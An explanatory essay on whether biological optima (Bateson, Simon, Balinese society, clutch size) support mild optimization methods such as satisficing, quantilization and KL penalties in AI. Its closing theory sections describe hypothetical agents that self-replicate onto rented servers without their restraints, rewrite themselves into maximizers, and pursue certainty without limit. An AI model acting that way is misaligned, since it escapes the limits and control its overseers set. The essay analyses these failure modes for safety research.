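# Ecological optima as an argument for mild optimization in AI

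## Bateson's claim and the methods it is said to support

In AI safety, mild optimization means any design that seeks good results without searching for the highest possible score. One argument for it starts from biology. An organism needs many things, and each seems to have a best amount, above which more does harm. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson stated this as a general principle in 1979. Does the principle support three ways of making an AI system optimize less hard, namely satisficing, quantilization and KL-regularized optimization?

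### Bateson's claim

Bateson (1904–1980) was the son of the geneticist William Bateson. He earned his degree in anthropology, did fieldwork in New Guinea and Bali, and later worked in psychiatry, where he developed the double-bind theory of schizophrenia. Much of his thinking drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things.

In a short section of *Mind and Nature*, within a chapter on elementary ideas he thought schools neglected, Bateson (1979) denies that biology contains any monotone values, meaning things of which more is always better. According to Bateson, everything an organism needs or enjoys has an optimal quantity, below which the organism has too little and above which the thing becomes toxic. His example is calcium. An animal needs a certain amount in its diet, and more than that poisons it.

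Bateson treats money as the exception, since 1,001 dollars always counts as better than 1,000. But he suspects that money also becomes toxic at some point, judging by what it does to the people who own it. He calls the belief that more money is always better "antibiological", though he notes that living things can learn it.

Bateson's section runs to about a page and takes up a theme from his 1949 essay on Bali. It offers examples rather than measurements, which fits a chapter about things every schoolchild ought to know. His claim covers all objects and experiences, and he qualifies it with "probably" only when he reaches human relationships.

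The next section of the book comes closer to an explanation. In a fable, a geneticist breeds a horse twice as long, high and thick as an ordinary one. It weighs eight times as much, but its skin has only four times the area and its windpipe only four times the cross-section. The horse overheats, pants all day and cannot stand up. Bateson concludes that trouble follows when quantities that grow at different rates depend on one another. Geometry alone can therefore produce an optimum size, regardless of the animal's preferences.

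### Proxies, maximizers and overoptimization

In AI, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. Suppose a school wants well-fed children and buys a program to plan their lunches. The school can't measure every day how well fed the children are, so it scores each menu by a proxy, the share of the food that they eat.

At first, optimizing the proxy helps. Boiled cabbage scores badly, and when the program replaces it with something the children like, they leave less and eat better. Menus of chips and custard in small portions score even higher because the children finish everything, but the children are worse fed than before. This is overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving and gets worse.

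Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers training chatbots from people's judgments of their answers, describes the same curve in language models. The training score keeps rising while the quality that users would notice peaks and then falls. Models learn, for instance, to write long, confident answers that score well but help no more than shorter ones. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A canteen program that had overfitted would fail with next year's pupils, but one that had overoptimized would still get clean plates from them, because its fault is in what it measures.

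Social scientists call this problem Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. The more people use an indicator as a target, the less reliably it measures what they cared about. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen applies the law to AI. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he gives the example of teachers who drill pupils for an exam at the expense of understanding.

How far a program moves along this curve depends on its optimization pressure, meaning how strongly it selects for high scores. Picking the best of three menus applies little pressure, and picking the best of a million applies a lot. A maximizer, at the far end of the curve, is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected score, which is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A canteen maximizer compares every menu it can generate and serves the one with the highest expected score, even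 if that menu beats a perfectly good lunch by only a tenth of a percent. The children's nourishment doesn't affect the choice, because the score leaves it out.

### Three ways of optimizing less hard

Satisficing means accepting an option that reaches a set threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) identifies two elements in his account: an aspiration level, which is the threshold, and a search. In the canteen, the school might require that the children eat at least 85 percent of a menu. The program goes through menus one at a time and serves the first that qualifies. Simon also let the threshold change, so the program could lower it after a run of failures and keep searching.

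A menu of chips and custard also passes the 85 percent test. The order in which the program checks menus determines whether the children get it, and the threshold does not make it less likely to be chosen than a decent menu.

Simon, like Bateson, had living things in mind. He wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. But his reason for stopping early was that finding the best option is often impossible, whereas Bateson's concern was that too much of a thing does harm. An animal with unlimited powers of calculation would not need to satisfice in Simon's sense, but too much calcium would still poison it. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing may fall short of optimizing when one can list all the outcomes and their probabilities, but that a satisficing rule can beat more elaborate methods when one cannot.

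Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed quantilization in a paper for a 2016 conference. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimization and is often based on what people do. In the canteen example, it covers the menus that school cooks write, with common menus more probable than odd ones. The quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction *q* of this distribution. If *q* is one tenth, the program sorts the cooks' menus by expected score, keeps the top tenth, and draws one at random in proportion to how often the cooks would write it. Daily chips and custard may well be in that top tenth, but the program will seldom draw it because hardly any cook would write such a menu.

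MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. It also presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, though a satisficer needs only a score and a threshold, while a quantilizer also needs a baseline of normal behavior. The quantilizer inherits any faults in that baseline.

KL-regularized optimization also keeps a system near a base distribution, but does so by penalizing drift. Developers use it mainly on language models. They start with a model that already writes sensible text, then train it to get a higher reward, minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from its base. To calculate it, they divide the probability the trained model gives each output by the probability the base model gives it, then average the logarithm of this ratio over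 the trained model's outputs. The divergence is zero when both models give every output the same probability, and grows as the trained model comes to favour outputs that the base model would seldom produce.

A canteen program of this type would first learn to imitate the cooks. It would then earn points for clean plates and lose points for shifting toward menus the cooks would rarely write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains the penalty in much the same way, as a deduction for making unlikely responses more likely. The penalty does not forbid any dish. If custard raises the score by enough to offset the penalty, the program will serve more custard, so the outcome depends heavily on how large a penalty the school sets.

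Of these methods, only the KL penalty is established in industry. According to the regularization chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which Lambert has kept up to date, most implementations of that kind of training include the penalty as of 2026. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a course on the subject that several recent recipes for training reasoning models and software agents leave it out. Those systems often learn from answers that a program can check, and such rewards are harder to game than those from a reward model trained on human preferences.

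### Where an optimum can sit

"There is a best amount" can refer to quite different things in the canteen.

It can refer to a quantity in the world, such as the calcium in a lunch. Bateson writes about quantities of this kind. The best amount of calcium depends on children's bodies and stays the same whether a cook, a satisficer or a maximizer plans the meal.

An agent's goal can also include an optimum. The school could drop the clean-plate score and tell the program to keep calcium between two limits. The goal is then a target range, and both too little and too much calcium count as bad. Such designs are modeled on homeostasis, the process by which a body corrects deviations to keep internal conditions such as temperature within limits. Heylighen traces a general version of the idea to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within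 limits rather than increasing one number. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a homeostatic design can reward the agent for reducing a need. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) points out that this caps the reward, because the agent cannot reduce a need by more than the amount it started with.

The amount of optimization pressure can also have an optimum. The children get cabbage if the canteen program tries too few menus and custard if it tries too many. Quantilization and KL penalties address this by limiting how far selection for the score can move behaviour away from the base. Lambert describes an early KL penalty for language models that worked much like a thermostat. Researchers picked a target for the KL divergence, and a controller raised the penalty when the model had drifted too far and lowered it when the model had drifted too little. Holding to a target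 was useful partly because it made separate training runs comparable, but the controller could not determine which amount of drift was best for users.

It is harder to say whether Bateson's claim supports satisficing. A satisficing program does not need to keep searching once it reaches its threshold, which lowers the optimization pressure, but the threshold sets no upper limit and so is not a target range.

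These distinctions matter because an optimal amount of one thing, such as calcium, does not imply an optimal amount of another, such as search. Suppose the school knows exactly how children's health rises and falls with calcium, and scores menus by that curve. A maximizer will then serve the right amount of calcium, even if it tries a million menus to find it. Bateson's principle alone is therefore advice about what to put in the score. It becomes a reason to search less hard only with the further premise that the score is wrong in some way nobody has noticed. The principle does suggest one way scores go wrong. A designer who rewards "more calcium" has written a score that keeps rising after the benefit has peaked. Such a score gives good guidance while the children are short of calcium but becomes dangerous once they have enough.

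According to Heylighen, natural selection has given organisms values that aim at maximizing fitness, meaning survival, growth and reproduction. The best amount of calcium is then the amount at which fitness is highest. Bateson can therefore be right about calcium even if evolution favours more fitness without limit. His claim concerns what an organism takes in and experiences, and it leaves open whether fitness itself has an optimum beyond which more is worse.

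Training complicates the middle case, the optimum in a goal. Some trained systems may be learned optimizers, which themselves search for ways to reach a goal, and that goal may differ from the objective their designers trained them on. A school could reward a program for staying within a calcium range and end up with one that pursues something else that correlated with staying in that range during training.

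### From biology to AI safety

Bateson does not discuss the goals of AI systems in his passages on monotone values. Others have connected the two, and they use the biology differently.

Roland Pihlakas, who builds safety tests for AI agents, argued in January 2025 that such agents should have several goals at once, each with a target range, because organisms work that way. He calls the active avoidance of "too much" a stricter principle than mild optimization, with which it only partly overlaps. It is clearly stricter about quantity, since a satisficer told to make at least 100 paperclips may make 10,000, while an agent with a target range around 100 would avoid making that many. But a target range doesn't limit how much effort an agent may spend on staying inside it, which quantilization and KL penalties are meant to do.

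Heylighen starts from similar biology but concludes that the usual fears of runaway AI goals do not apply to language models. He argues that organisms must maintain themselves to stay alive, whereas language models produce outputs for others and have no such drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* relies less on the comparison with biology. It uses hunger to motivate a design and makes no claim about evolved rewards, so the evidence for the design has to come from experiments with artificial agents.

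## Observations of organisms and societies

Bateson's page on monotone values condensed an argument he had made at length thirty years earlier in "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949), which he reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972). The essay was based on fieldwork that he and the anthropologist Margaret Mead did in Bali in the late 1930s. It provides an example beyond calcium and money, a whole society in which, as Bateson saw it, hardly anyone tried to maximize anything simple.

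### Bateson's essay on Bali

Before working in Bali, Bateson had studied the Iatmul of New Guinea and described a pattern among them that he named schismogenesis. One man boasts, his rival boasts louder, and the first man has to outdo him. Dominance can also escalate, with each act of submission inviting more bullying. Such loops speed up until something restrains them, and Bateson suspected that people everywhere tend to enter them.

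Gregory Bateson found few cycles of escalating rivalry or hostility in Bali. Two men who had quarrelled would register the quarrel with the rajah's local representative, agreeing that whoever spoke to the other would pay a fine. This did not reconcile them, but it kept the hostility from growing. Ranks in the caste system and the village council were rigid, so nobody could compete for a higher one. People in one village explained that an attacker would find the old ditch around it, and then there would be no fight.

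The Balinese handled money in a similar way. They were careful with small sums, saved until they had enough for a ceremony, spent large sums on it and began again. Bateson compared this to a relaxation oscillation, in which a quantity builds up to a threshold, discharges and builds up again. The few people who tried to steadily increase their wealth seemed odd to their neighbours, some of whom disliked them for it.

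The village treasury had its own rule, "The village does not lose." When the village sold an animal from its herd, it could not accept less than it had paid. Bateson stresses that the rule sets a lower limit and does not require the village to make as much as it can.

These habits resemble satisficing more than an animal's need for calcium. The saver stops after saving enough, and the treasury has a minimum. Neither habit implies that a surplus is harmful, and a village could sell a cow for ten times its cost without breaking any rule. The essay therefore contains two ideas that the 1979 passage conflates: that people can be content with reaching a threshold, and that too much of a thing does damage.

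Bateson compares Bali with the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games. The players in that theory care about one thing, usually money, and are clever enough to solve any problem the game presents. They never get bored, and a loser can go on losing forever. Mammals, by contrast, need many things that cannot replace one another, such as calcium, vitamins, amino acids and oxygen, and they have to keep their supply of each within tolerable limits. Bateson also doubts that mammals' preferences are always transitive, which would mean that an animal preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This doubt is more fundamental than the point about limits, because an animal with a best amount of everything could still rank all its options on a single scale, while an animal with circular preferences could not.

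Bateson attributes many people's pursuit of money or prestige to competition. He argues that once people recognize a situation as a contest, their many values are reduced to a few simple ones, or even to one monotone scale. On this account, the desire for more without limit comes from the social setting, which can instill it in people even though they are mammals and their bodies work quite differently.

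Bateson admits one exception in Bali, the village fine, which he calls the one simple quantity that the Balinese appear to maximize. The fine usually starts small and rises steeply if the offender delays. If he seems to be defying the village, it jumps to an enormous sum and he loses his membership until he gives in, after which the village may forgive part of the fine. Bateson's description seems too strong, because a village that wanted the largest possible fine would not forgive any of it. The fine behaves more like a spring, pulling the offender back harder the further he moves from compliance.

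To explain how a society might remain stable, Bateson imagines competing players who can go bankrupt and an umpire who wants to prevent that. The umpire can change the rules or the odds. He is in more or less continual conflict with the players, because they push quantities up and he tries to stop any quantity from growing out of control. Bateson then replaces the umpire with a council of all the players, who compete on ordinary days and restrain competition when they meet. Finally, he gives the players a Balinese upbringing, so that they also avoid escalation outside the council.

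In Bateson's model, the umpire tries "to maximize the chances against the maximization of any single simple variable." Maximization therefore remains in the model, but it has moved from the players to the umpire who keeps them in check. We can't learn from Bali whether an umpire who pursued that aim with unlimited skill would be safe, because the councils there consisted of ordinary villagers who had to live with their own decisions.

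### Ashby's note on stability

Bateson bases the general claim behind the umpire on "Effect of Controls on Stability", a short note by Ross Ashby that *Nature* published in 1945. He credits Ashby with showing that a complex interactive system lasts only if something prevents any variable from being maximized, because a variable that keeps rising will change the system irreversibly. He also credits Ashby with the point that some variables must be free to move. For example, a steam engine's governor has weights that swing outward as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If someone clamps the weights, the engine will probably not hold its speed.

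A small example shows why clamping can do harm. Let *x* and *y* be two quantities, measured as distances from their normal levels, which change at these rates:

rate of change of *x* = *x* − 2*y*

rate of change of *y* = 2*x* − 3*y*

Left alone, a rise in *x* would reinforce itself. But it also raises *y*, which pushes *x* back down, and both return to zero after a disturbance. If a cautious controller holds *y* at zero, it removes the movement that kept the system stable. The rate of change of *x* then equals *x*, so the slightest disturbance grows exponentially.

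This result about controls is real, but it lends little support to the sweeping claim about maximization, because holding a variable still is a different intervention from driving it upward. A steady state can also be an extreme of some quantity. A marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl is stable, and its height is at a minimum. Later in the essay, Bateson limits the claim to preventing the maximization of any simple variable whose excessive increase would cause irreversible change. That version is hard to dispute, though it doesn't specify which variables those are.

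Ashby's mathematics applies to systems without motives, such as engines, and Bateson adds a claim about human motives. He proposes that people can come to value balance for its own sake, and he connects this with Balinese carvings, the importance of knowing one's compass directions and a child's fear of losing support. He concedes that he cannot quantify the evidence from the carvings. The example of the clamped governor also complicates turning Bateson's principle into a rule for machines, since it suggests that holding a variable too tightly can be as dangerous as leaving it uncontrolled.

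### Simon's organism

Simon reached satisficing from a different direction. "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) started from the limits of the organism making the choice, and in it Simon promised a sequel on the organism's environment. The sequel, "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956), is a thought experiment about a very simple animal with limited room to store food. The animal explores, eats what it finds, and rests once it has met its need.

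Simon puts the animal in a branching maze with food at a few of the junctions. Its chance of survival depends on two features of the maze, the share *p* of junctions that have food and the number *d* of paths leading on from each, and on two features of the animal, the number *v* of moves ahead it can see and the number *H* of moves it can make between meals before it starves. Each move brings *d*ᵛ new junctions into view. The animal must spot food while it still has *v* moves left to reach it, so it has *H* − *v* moves for searching and will see *N* = (*H* − *v*) × *d*ᵛ new junctions in that time. The chance that none of them has food is (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

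Suppose that one junction in a thousand has food, that each has four onward paths, and that the animal sees three moves ahead and can go 53 moves without eating. It then sees 50 × 64, or 3,200, new junctions while it still has time to reach food, and the chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, about 4 percent. An animal that runs this risk before every meal has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching its hundredth meal. If it can see one move further, the risk per meal drops below four in a million. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the maze, likewise shows how much vision matters where food is rare.

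Satisficing follows almost directly from this. At each junction the animal needs to know only whether food is in sight. If it is, the animal goes to it, and otherwise it takes any path. It doesn't need to compare meals, because it can store only so much and any meal will keep it alive until the next. Simon extends the argument to an animal with several needs. It can attend to whichever is pressing, provided its reserves of the others last, and it never has to work out how much water a unit of food is worth. This fits Bateson's remark that one nutrient cannot replace another.

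However, the argument depends heavily on the maze. If food becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, including the first animal's rule, its risk of starving before its next meal rises from 4 to about 73 percent. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, stresses that in Simon's work the structure of the surroundings matters as much as the workings of the mind. He notes that Simon saw a likeness between this account and the work of Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who built small robots that steered by light.

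Nothing in the maze corresponds to poisoning by calcium either. Simon came closer to Bateson's worry in his only short story, which the blog post *a short story by herbert simon* (2020) reprints from his autobiography. Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms, a few of which contain a laid table. At first he eats whatever he finds, spending about three hours a day looking for food, with ten left over for wandering and daydreaming. Then he develops a taste for white French bread, and later for olives and caviar. He begins to score each meal, giving 10 or 15 points for a favourite food and a bonus of 5 if he hasn't had it lately. Soon he is walking twenty or thirty miles a day and losing weight, and his scores are falling.

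Simon wrote the fable to illustrate his theory, so it proves nothing about people. But it does separate two kinds of harm. Hugo suffers from the effort of searching for caviar and from standards that rise faster than the castle can meet them, but the caviar itself never makes him ill. Once, he passes four tables, grows famished, and three hours later accepts a fifth that is no better. Simon's theory allows the searcher's threshold to fall in this way, and according to *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), a movable threshold assures that the searcher will find something satisfactory in the long run.

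The biologist Nigel Franks found it surprising that behavioural ecologists had largely neglected Simon's paper, given that it centres on an animal searching for food. *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making* (2015) came closer to Simon's scenario with an experiment in which people chose between gambles presented either as foraging or as a casino game. A model in which people tried to avoid starvation fitted their choices better than standard economic models did. Participants also gave more weight to the risk of starving than to the equivalent risk of winning nothing in the casino, although none of them could actually starve.

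Animals that feed in patches are a similar but more ambiguous case. A standard theorem specifies when an animal should leave a patch whose food is running out if it is to maximize its average intake. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2019) reports that animals in most studies stay longer than that, and explains this as satisficing. When food is plentiful, a little more of it adds little and an animal may do better to watch for threats, but when food is scarce, survival depends on maximizing the rate of intake. The same animal may therefore appear to satisfice or to maximize depending on how much food is available.

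### Bali after Bateson

Simon invented his maze, whereas Bateson claimed to be describing a real place. Others who studied Bali have disputed the description.

In "Deep Play" (1972), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described the cockfights he had watched in a Balinese village in 1958. The birds' owners and their allies placed large, even-money bets in the centre of the ring, and the biggest fights set men of similar standing against one another. Geertz argued that they bet far more than the money could justify because their prestige was at stake. This looks very much like the rivalry that Bateson had found missing. Yet Geertz also held that no cockfight really changed anyone's rank. Bateson could have accepted that the men acted out a contest for status in a society that gave them little chance of winning a real one.

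A footnote in the same essay describes killings that are harder to reconcile with a steady state. In December 1965, after a failed coup in Jakarta, between 40,000 and 80,000 of Bali's about two million people died within two weeks, most of them killed by other Balinese. Whatever restrained conflict in the 1930s did not prevent these deaths. Bateson himself mentions an earlier episode that fits badly, a Balinese kingdom's conquest of the neighbouring island of Lombok in the eighteenth century. He supposes that a very different psychology of war developed there, and leaves the matter for others to study.

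In *The Balinese People* (1992), the psychiatrists Gordon Jensen and Luh Ketut Suryani, who is Balinese, reexamined Bateson and Mead's account of Balinese character. They objected that Bateson and Mead had generalized from a poor mountain village unlike most of the island and had misread ordinary interactions between mothers and children. The second objection bears on a weak point in the 1949 essay, where Bateson attributes adults' dislike of escalation partly to mothers who excite a child and then lose interest. If he misread the mothers, his description of rigid ranks and registered quarrels may still be accurate, but he loses his explanation of why people were content with them.

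The most instructive evidence comes from Bali's rice terraces, which Bateson's essay does not discuss. Balinese farmers belong to irrigation associations called *subaks*, and a network of water temples coordinates when each *subak* plants. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who described the system in *Priests and Programmers* (1991), found that the timing involves a trade-off between controlling pests and sharing water. If neighbouring *subaks* plant together, their fields lie fallow together and the pests run out of food, but the *subaks* all need water at once. The best amount of coordination is therefore intermediate, enough to limit pests without causing water shortages.

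In the 1970s the Indonesian government urged farmers to grow new varieties of rice as often as they could, regardless of the temple calendar. Water ran short, pests multiplied and harvests failed. This is a clear case of people increasing one variable, the number of crops per year, until they damaged the conditions it depended on.

In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer investigated what had previously kept the system in balance by simulating 172 *subaks* along two rivers. Each *subak* began with a random planting schedule and, after each year, copied the schedule of whichever neighbour had the largest harvest. The simulation included no goal of balance and no central supervisor. Even so, the schedules settled into coordinated groups much like those of the real temples, and harvests rose. "Adaptive Self-Organization of Bali's Ancient Rice Terraces", published by Lansing and colleagues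 in 2017, compared the patchwork of planting that such a model produces with satellite images of the island and found similar patterns. In the model, farmers who each seek a better harvest can bring the whole system close to the largest total harvest.

So local yield-seeking can produce a system-wide balance, at least in a model that resembles the real terraces. This counts against reading Bateson as saying that balance requires people not to seek more. The government programme and the simulated farmers had the same goal but used different measures of success. A neighbour's harvest already reflects water shortages and pests, while the number of crops planted does not. The simulated farmers also searched very little, choosing among a few schedules that somebody nearby had tried. Lansing's models do not separate the effect of the better measure from that of the limited search, and it would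 be useful to know how a *subak* that could compare millions of untried schedules would fare.

### Optima that come from maximizing

Biologists routinely use maximization, often to explain the optima that Bateson had in mind. Natural selection favours variants that leave more descendants, so biologists often explain an animal's size or diet by asking which size or diet would lead to the most descendants.

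Suppose a bird lays *n* eggs and each chick survives with probability 1 − *n*/12, because a larger brood means less food for each. The expected number of survivors is *n* × (1 − *n*/12). Two eggs give 1.67 survivors, four give 2.67, six give the maximum of 3, eight give 2.67, and twelve give none. As Bateson says, the number of eggs has an optimum, and a bird can lay too few or too many. But six is the optimum because it maximizes a different quantity, the number of survivors.

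The ornithologist David Lack proposed in the 1940s that selection sets clutch sizes in this way. Fieldworkers later found that many birds lay somewhat fewer eggs than the number that would produce the most young that year. One common explanation is that raising a large brood wears out the parents, so they have fewer offspring in later years. If each egg in the example also reduces the parents' future offspring by a fifth of a chick, the best number drops from six to five. A bird that laid six would leave fewer descendants over its life because it maximized the wrong quantity, this year's survivors.

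In *Made to Measure*, Bullock and Todd (1999) distinguish the ultimate goal that adaptations serve, which is reproduction, from nearer goals such as pumping blood, finding food or regulating temperature. Biologists can calculate the best possible behaviour as a benchmark without supposing that birds or other animals calculate it too. A body that keeps its temperature within a target range may therefore be the product of a process that favours more reproduction without limit. This makes it harder to use Bateson's claim as evidence of a general preference for moderation in nature.

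Selection does not protect the larger system either. Trees in a forest spend much of their growth on trunks, because a tree shorter than its neighbours gets little light. If all of them were half as tall, they would receive the same sunlight and save the wood. Each tree's best height depends on the height of the others, and is wasteful for the forest as a whole. This competition resembles the boasting that Bateson described among the Iatmul. The trees stop growing taller when the burden of more trunk outweighs the gain in light, which is one of the restraints Bateson lists for escalating systems, along with friction and fatigue.

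Ecologists have also grown wary of the idea that nature as a whole keeps a balance. Charles Elton, one of the founders of animal ecology, argued in 1930 that no such balance exists, because the numbers of wild animals vary constantly. Snowshoe hare populations in Canada rise and crash about every ten years, and the populations of lynx that eat them follow. Both species have persisted, so a system can last without holding its variables near any best value. Bateson's case is therefore much stronger for a body, where temperature and blood chemistry have narrow limits, than for a forest or an island.

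### Behaviour and the rule behind it

Suppose an ornithologist finds a population of birds that always lay five eggs, and five is the best number. The birds might inherit the number five, or they might stop laying when their reserves fall to some level. They might also, though this is improbable, work out the consequences of every clutch size and choose the best. The ornithologist cannot tell which explanation is correct by counting eggs.

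In foraging models, different rules can perform almost equally well. *Trust your gut* (2018) compares simulated animals that estimate the current food supply by Bayes's theorem, the ideal way to learn from evidence, with animals that respond only to their own reserves. The simpler animals do almost as well. A well-fed animal has probably been living in good times, so its reserves carry much of the same information. The simpler animals also respond to their reserves in the way that natural selection would favour, so the result does not support rules that make no use of optimization.

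Even when behaviour looks clearly suboptimal, we cannot tell from it which rule an animal follows, or whether the rule is a good one. When two sites yield food at different rates, an animal would get the most food by going only to the better site, but many animals and people divide their visits roughly in proportion to the yields. Bullock and Todd report that psychologists have taken this as evidence of irrationality, while behavioural ecologists look for environments in which it would be beneficial. Bullock and Todd also warn that a mechanism can achieve nearly optimal results without consisting of parts that optimize. Conversely, parts that each act to improve their results can produce a balanced whole, as in Lansing's model of terraces.

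Another problem with arguing from living things is that most of the failures are gone, so the animals and villages available for study have rules that suited the conditions in which they lasted. The Balinese planting programme is good evidence that driving up one variable without limit can wreck a system that depends on many. It is much weaker evidence about what to do instead, because the village treasury stopped at a floor, the simulated farmers copied the best harvest in sight, and each worked in its own setting. Simon's animal would have starved in a poorer maze while following the same rule. Learning how a rule behaves when its score is wrong or its surroundings are new requires analysing the rule itself.

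## Theory: goals that can be satisfied

A Balinese villager who had saved enough for a ceremony could stop saving. Designers might similarly give an AI agent a goal it can fully meet, hoping it would then stop before doing damage. Whether it stops depends on the exact rule it uses to choose actions, and rules that sound alike can lead to very different behavior.

### Thresholds and targets

An expected-utility satisficer has a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a threshold *t*. It accepts any option *a* for which

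E[*U* | *a*] ≥ *t*

Here E[*U* | *a*] is the expected utility of *a*. The rule does not rank the acceptable options. Simon's animal similarly accepted any food in sight.

A homeostatic objective scores how far several variables are from their targets:

score = −Σ *wᵢ* × (*targetᵢ* − *actualᵢ*)²

The weight *wᵢ* reflects how much variable *i* matters. The best possible score is zero, which the agent gets when every variable is on target. (With target ranges, the distance would be to the nearest edge of the range.) If all weights are 1, a variable that is four units off lowers the score by 16 points, while two variables that are each two units off lower it by only 8 together. Bringing a variable from four units off to three raises the score by 7 points, but going from one to zero raises it by only 1. An agent with this score therefore tends to work on whichever need is furthest from its target.

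Pihlakas proposes this formula for AI agents and expects several benefits from it. An agent with many such goals can't neglect most of them for the sake of one, because the penalties for the neglected variables add up. Once every variable is close to its target, the agent can stop acting. It also has less to gain from extreme actions, since an agent with a score of −5 can gain at most 5 points from any plan. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to resist less when people want to correct it or switch it off. He has used this type of score in workforce-planning software for about fifteen years.

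However, the score has a maximum but no minimum, so an agent has a great deal to gain if someone pushes a variable far from its target. Pihlakas notes that an adversary could manipulate a homeostatic agent by creating an emergency for it. He also warns that an agent with an unreachable target might damage other variables while trying to reach it.

### A limited goal with unlimited means

Suppose an agent wants exactly 100 paperclips in a box and nothing else. Its utility is 1 if the box holds 100 and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its probability of success. It makes the paperclips, counts them and is 99 percent sure. It may have miscounted, or someone may take one. If counting again and installing a camera raise its certainty to 99.99 percent, its expected utility rises by 0.0099. Building a wall around the box might add a little more. The gains shrink but may never reach zero,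 so an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to stop if effort doesn't lower its utility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on the book, illustrates it with an agent that wants just ten paperclips.

A homeostatic objective has the same weakness. If the score is the negative of the squared distance from a target, uncertainty lowers the expected score, because the expected squared distance equals the squared distance of the average from the target, plus the variance. For example, if the target is 100 paperclips and the agent's best estimate of its count is 100 with a standard deviation of 2, its expected score is −4. Better counting that halves the standard deviation raises the score to −1, and the agent can reach zero only if it is certain that it has exactly 100.

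An expected-utility satisficer escapes this particular problem. With a threshold of 0.95, it can stop at 99 percent.

A penalty for effort can also make a maximizer stop. Suppose each round of checking cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth and subtracts 0.0005 units of utility. The first round raises the agent's chance of success from 99 to 99.9 percent, a gain of 0.009. The second raises it to 99.99 percent, a gain of 0.0009. A third would gain only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops.

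The stopping point depends on how much effort each round takes. If each round took a hundredth as much, the agent would continue to 99.9999 percent. The need for effort therefore restrains an agent least when it is so capable that almost everything takes little effort. Pihlakas foresees a related problem, that an AI might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it is safe. His remedy is to give safety checks diminishing returns too, but shrinking gains make an agent stop only if it has something better to do or a reason to save effort.

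This argument concerns an idealized agent. In a 2026 forum thread, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Jemal Young objected that the idea that agents become maximizers to reduce uncertainty has no empirical grounding so far. Young noted that developers train models to be helpful, a goal with no obvious end point, and the models still stop without trouble. This is a good reason not to expect every trained system to seek certainty. It is weaker evidence about a system that plans by maximizing a score, because a chatbot that stops after answering may not plan that way.

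### Delegating to a stronger optimizer

A penalty on effort applies only to what the agent itself does. A reader's comment on Pihlakas's post describes a lazy agent that finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around its paperclips because that's too much work. But it can rent a server and copy its own code there, leaving out the part that makes it lazy. The copy works tirelessly to raise the probability of success. The reader compared this to a person who can't concentrate at a desk job and takes a stimulant.

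In the example with rounds of checking, the agent gains 0.0099 by its own efforts, or 0.0089 after subtracting 0.001 for the effort. A tireless copy could make success nearly certain, a gain of almost 0.01. The agent does better by building the copy as long as that takes less effort than about two rounds of checking.

Having several goals does not remove the temptation. As the reader put it, the agent can eat lunch while its copy builds the fortress.

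Pihlakas agreed that this could happen but denied that the original agent could make the copy without consequences, since it would be accountable for whatever the copy did. He argued that a properly built copy would take all the original agent's targets into account and would stop adding to the walls once they began to harm something else. He also presented homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for a safe agent, which would need other properties too.

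This answers the objection for harms that the targets cover. An agent with a target for leaving its surroundings undisturbed loses points if its copy builds a fortress. But harms that no target covers don't lower the agent's score, and a tireless copy is likely to cause more of them. Being held accountable restrains the agent only if it lowers that score. Quantilizers have some protection because people seldom build such copies, but a threshold or a target contains no information about what people usually do.

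### Why a satisficer may become a maximizer

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a satisficer might also turn itself into a maximizer. With the same options, a maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer. So if a satisficer could reach its threshold by following some plan, it could also reach it by rewriting itself as a maximizer and leaving the planning to its new self. This is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

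The title overstates the general case. Commenters pointed out that a satisficer that already meets its threshold has no reason to change. It also has no reason to avoid changing. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong attributes this to the satisficing rule, which accepts every plan with higher expected utility than a plan that passes the threshold. The most extreme plan is therefore acceptable whenever any plan is.

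One reader of the 2011 post constructed a case in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally, the satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so Sally can meet her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the toss. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would still play this game as a maximizer would.

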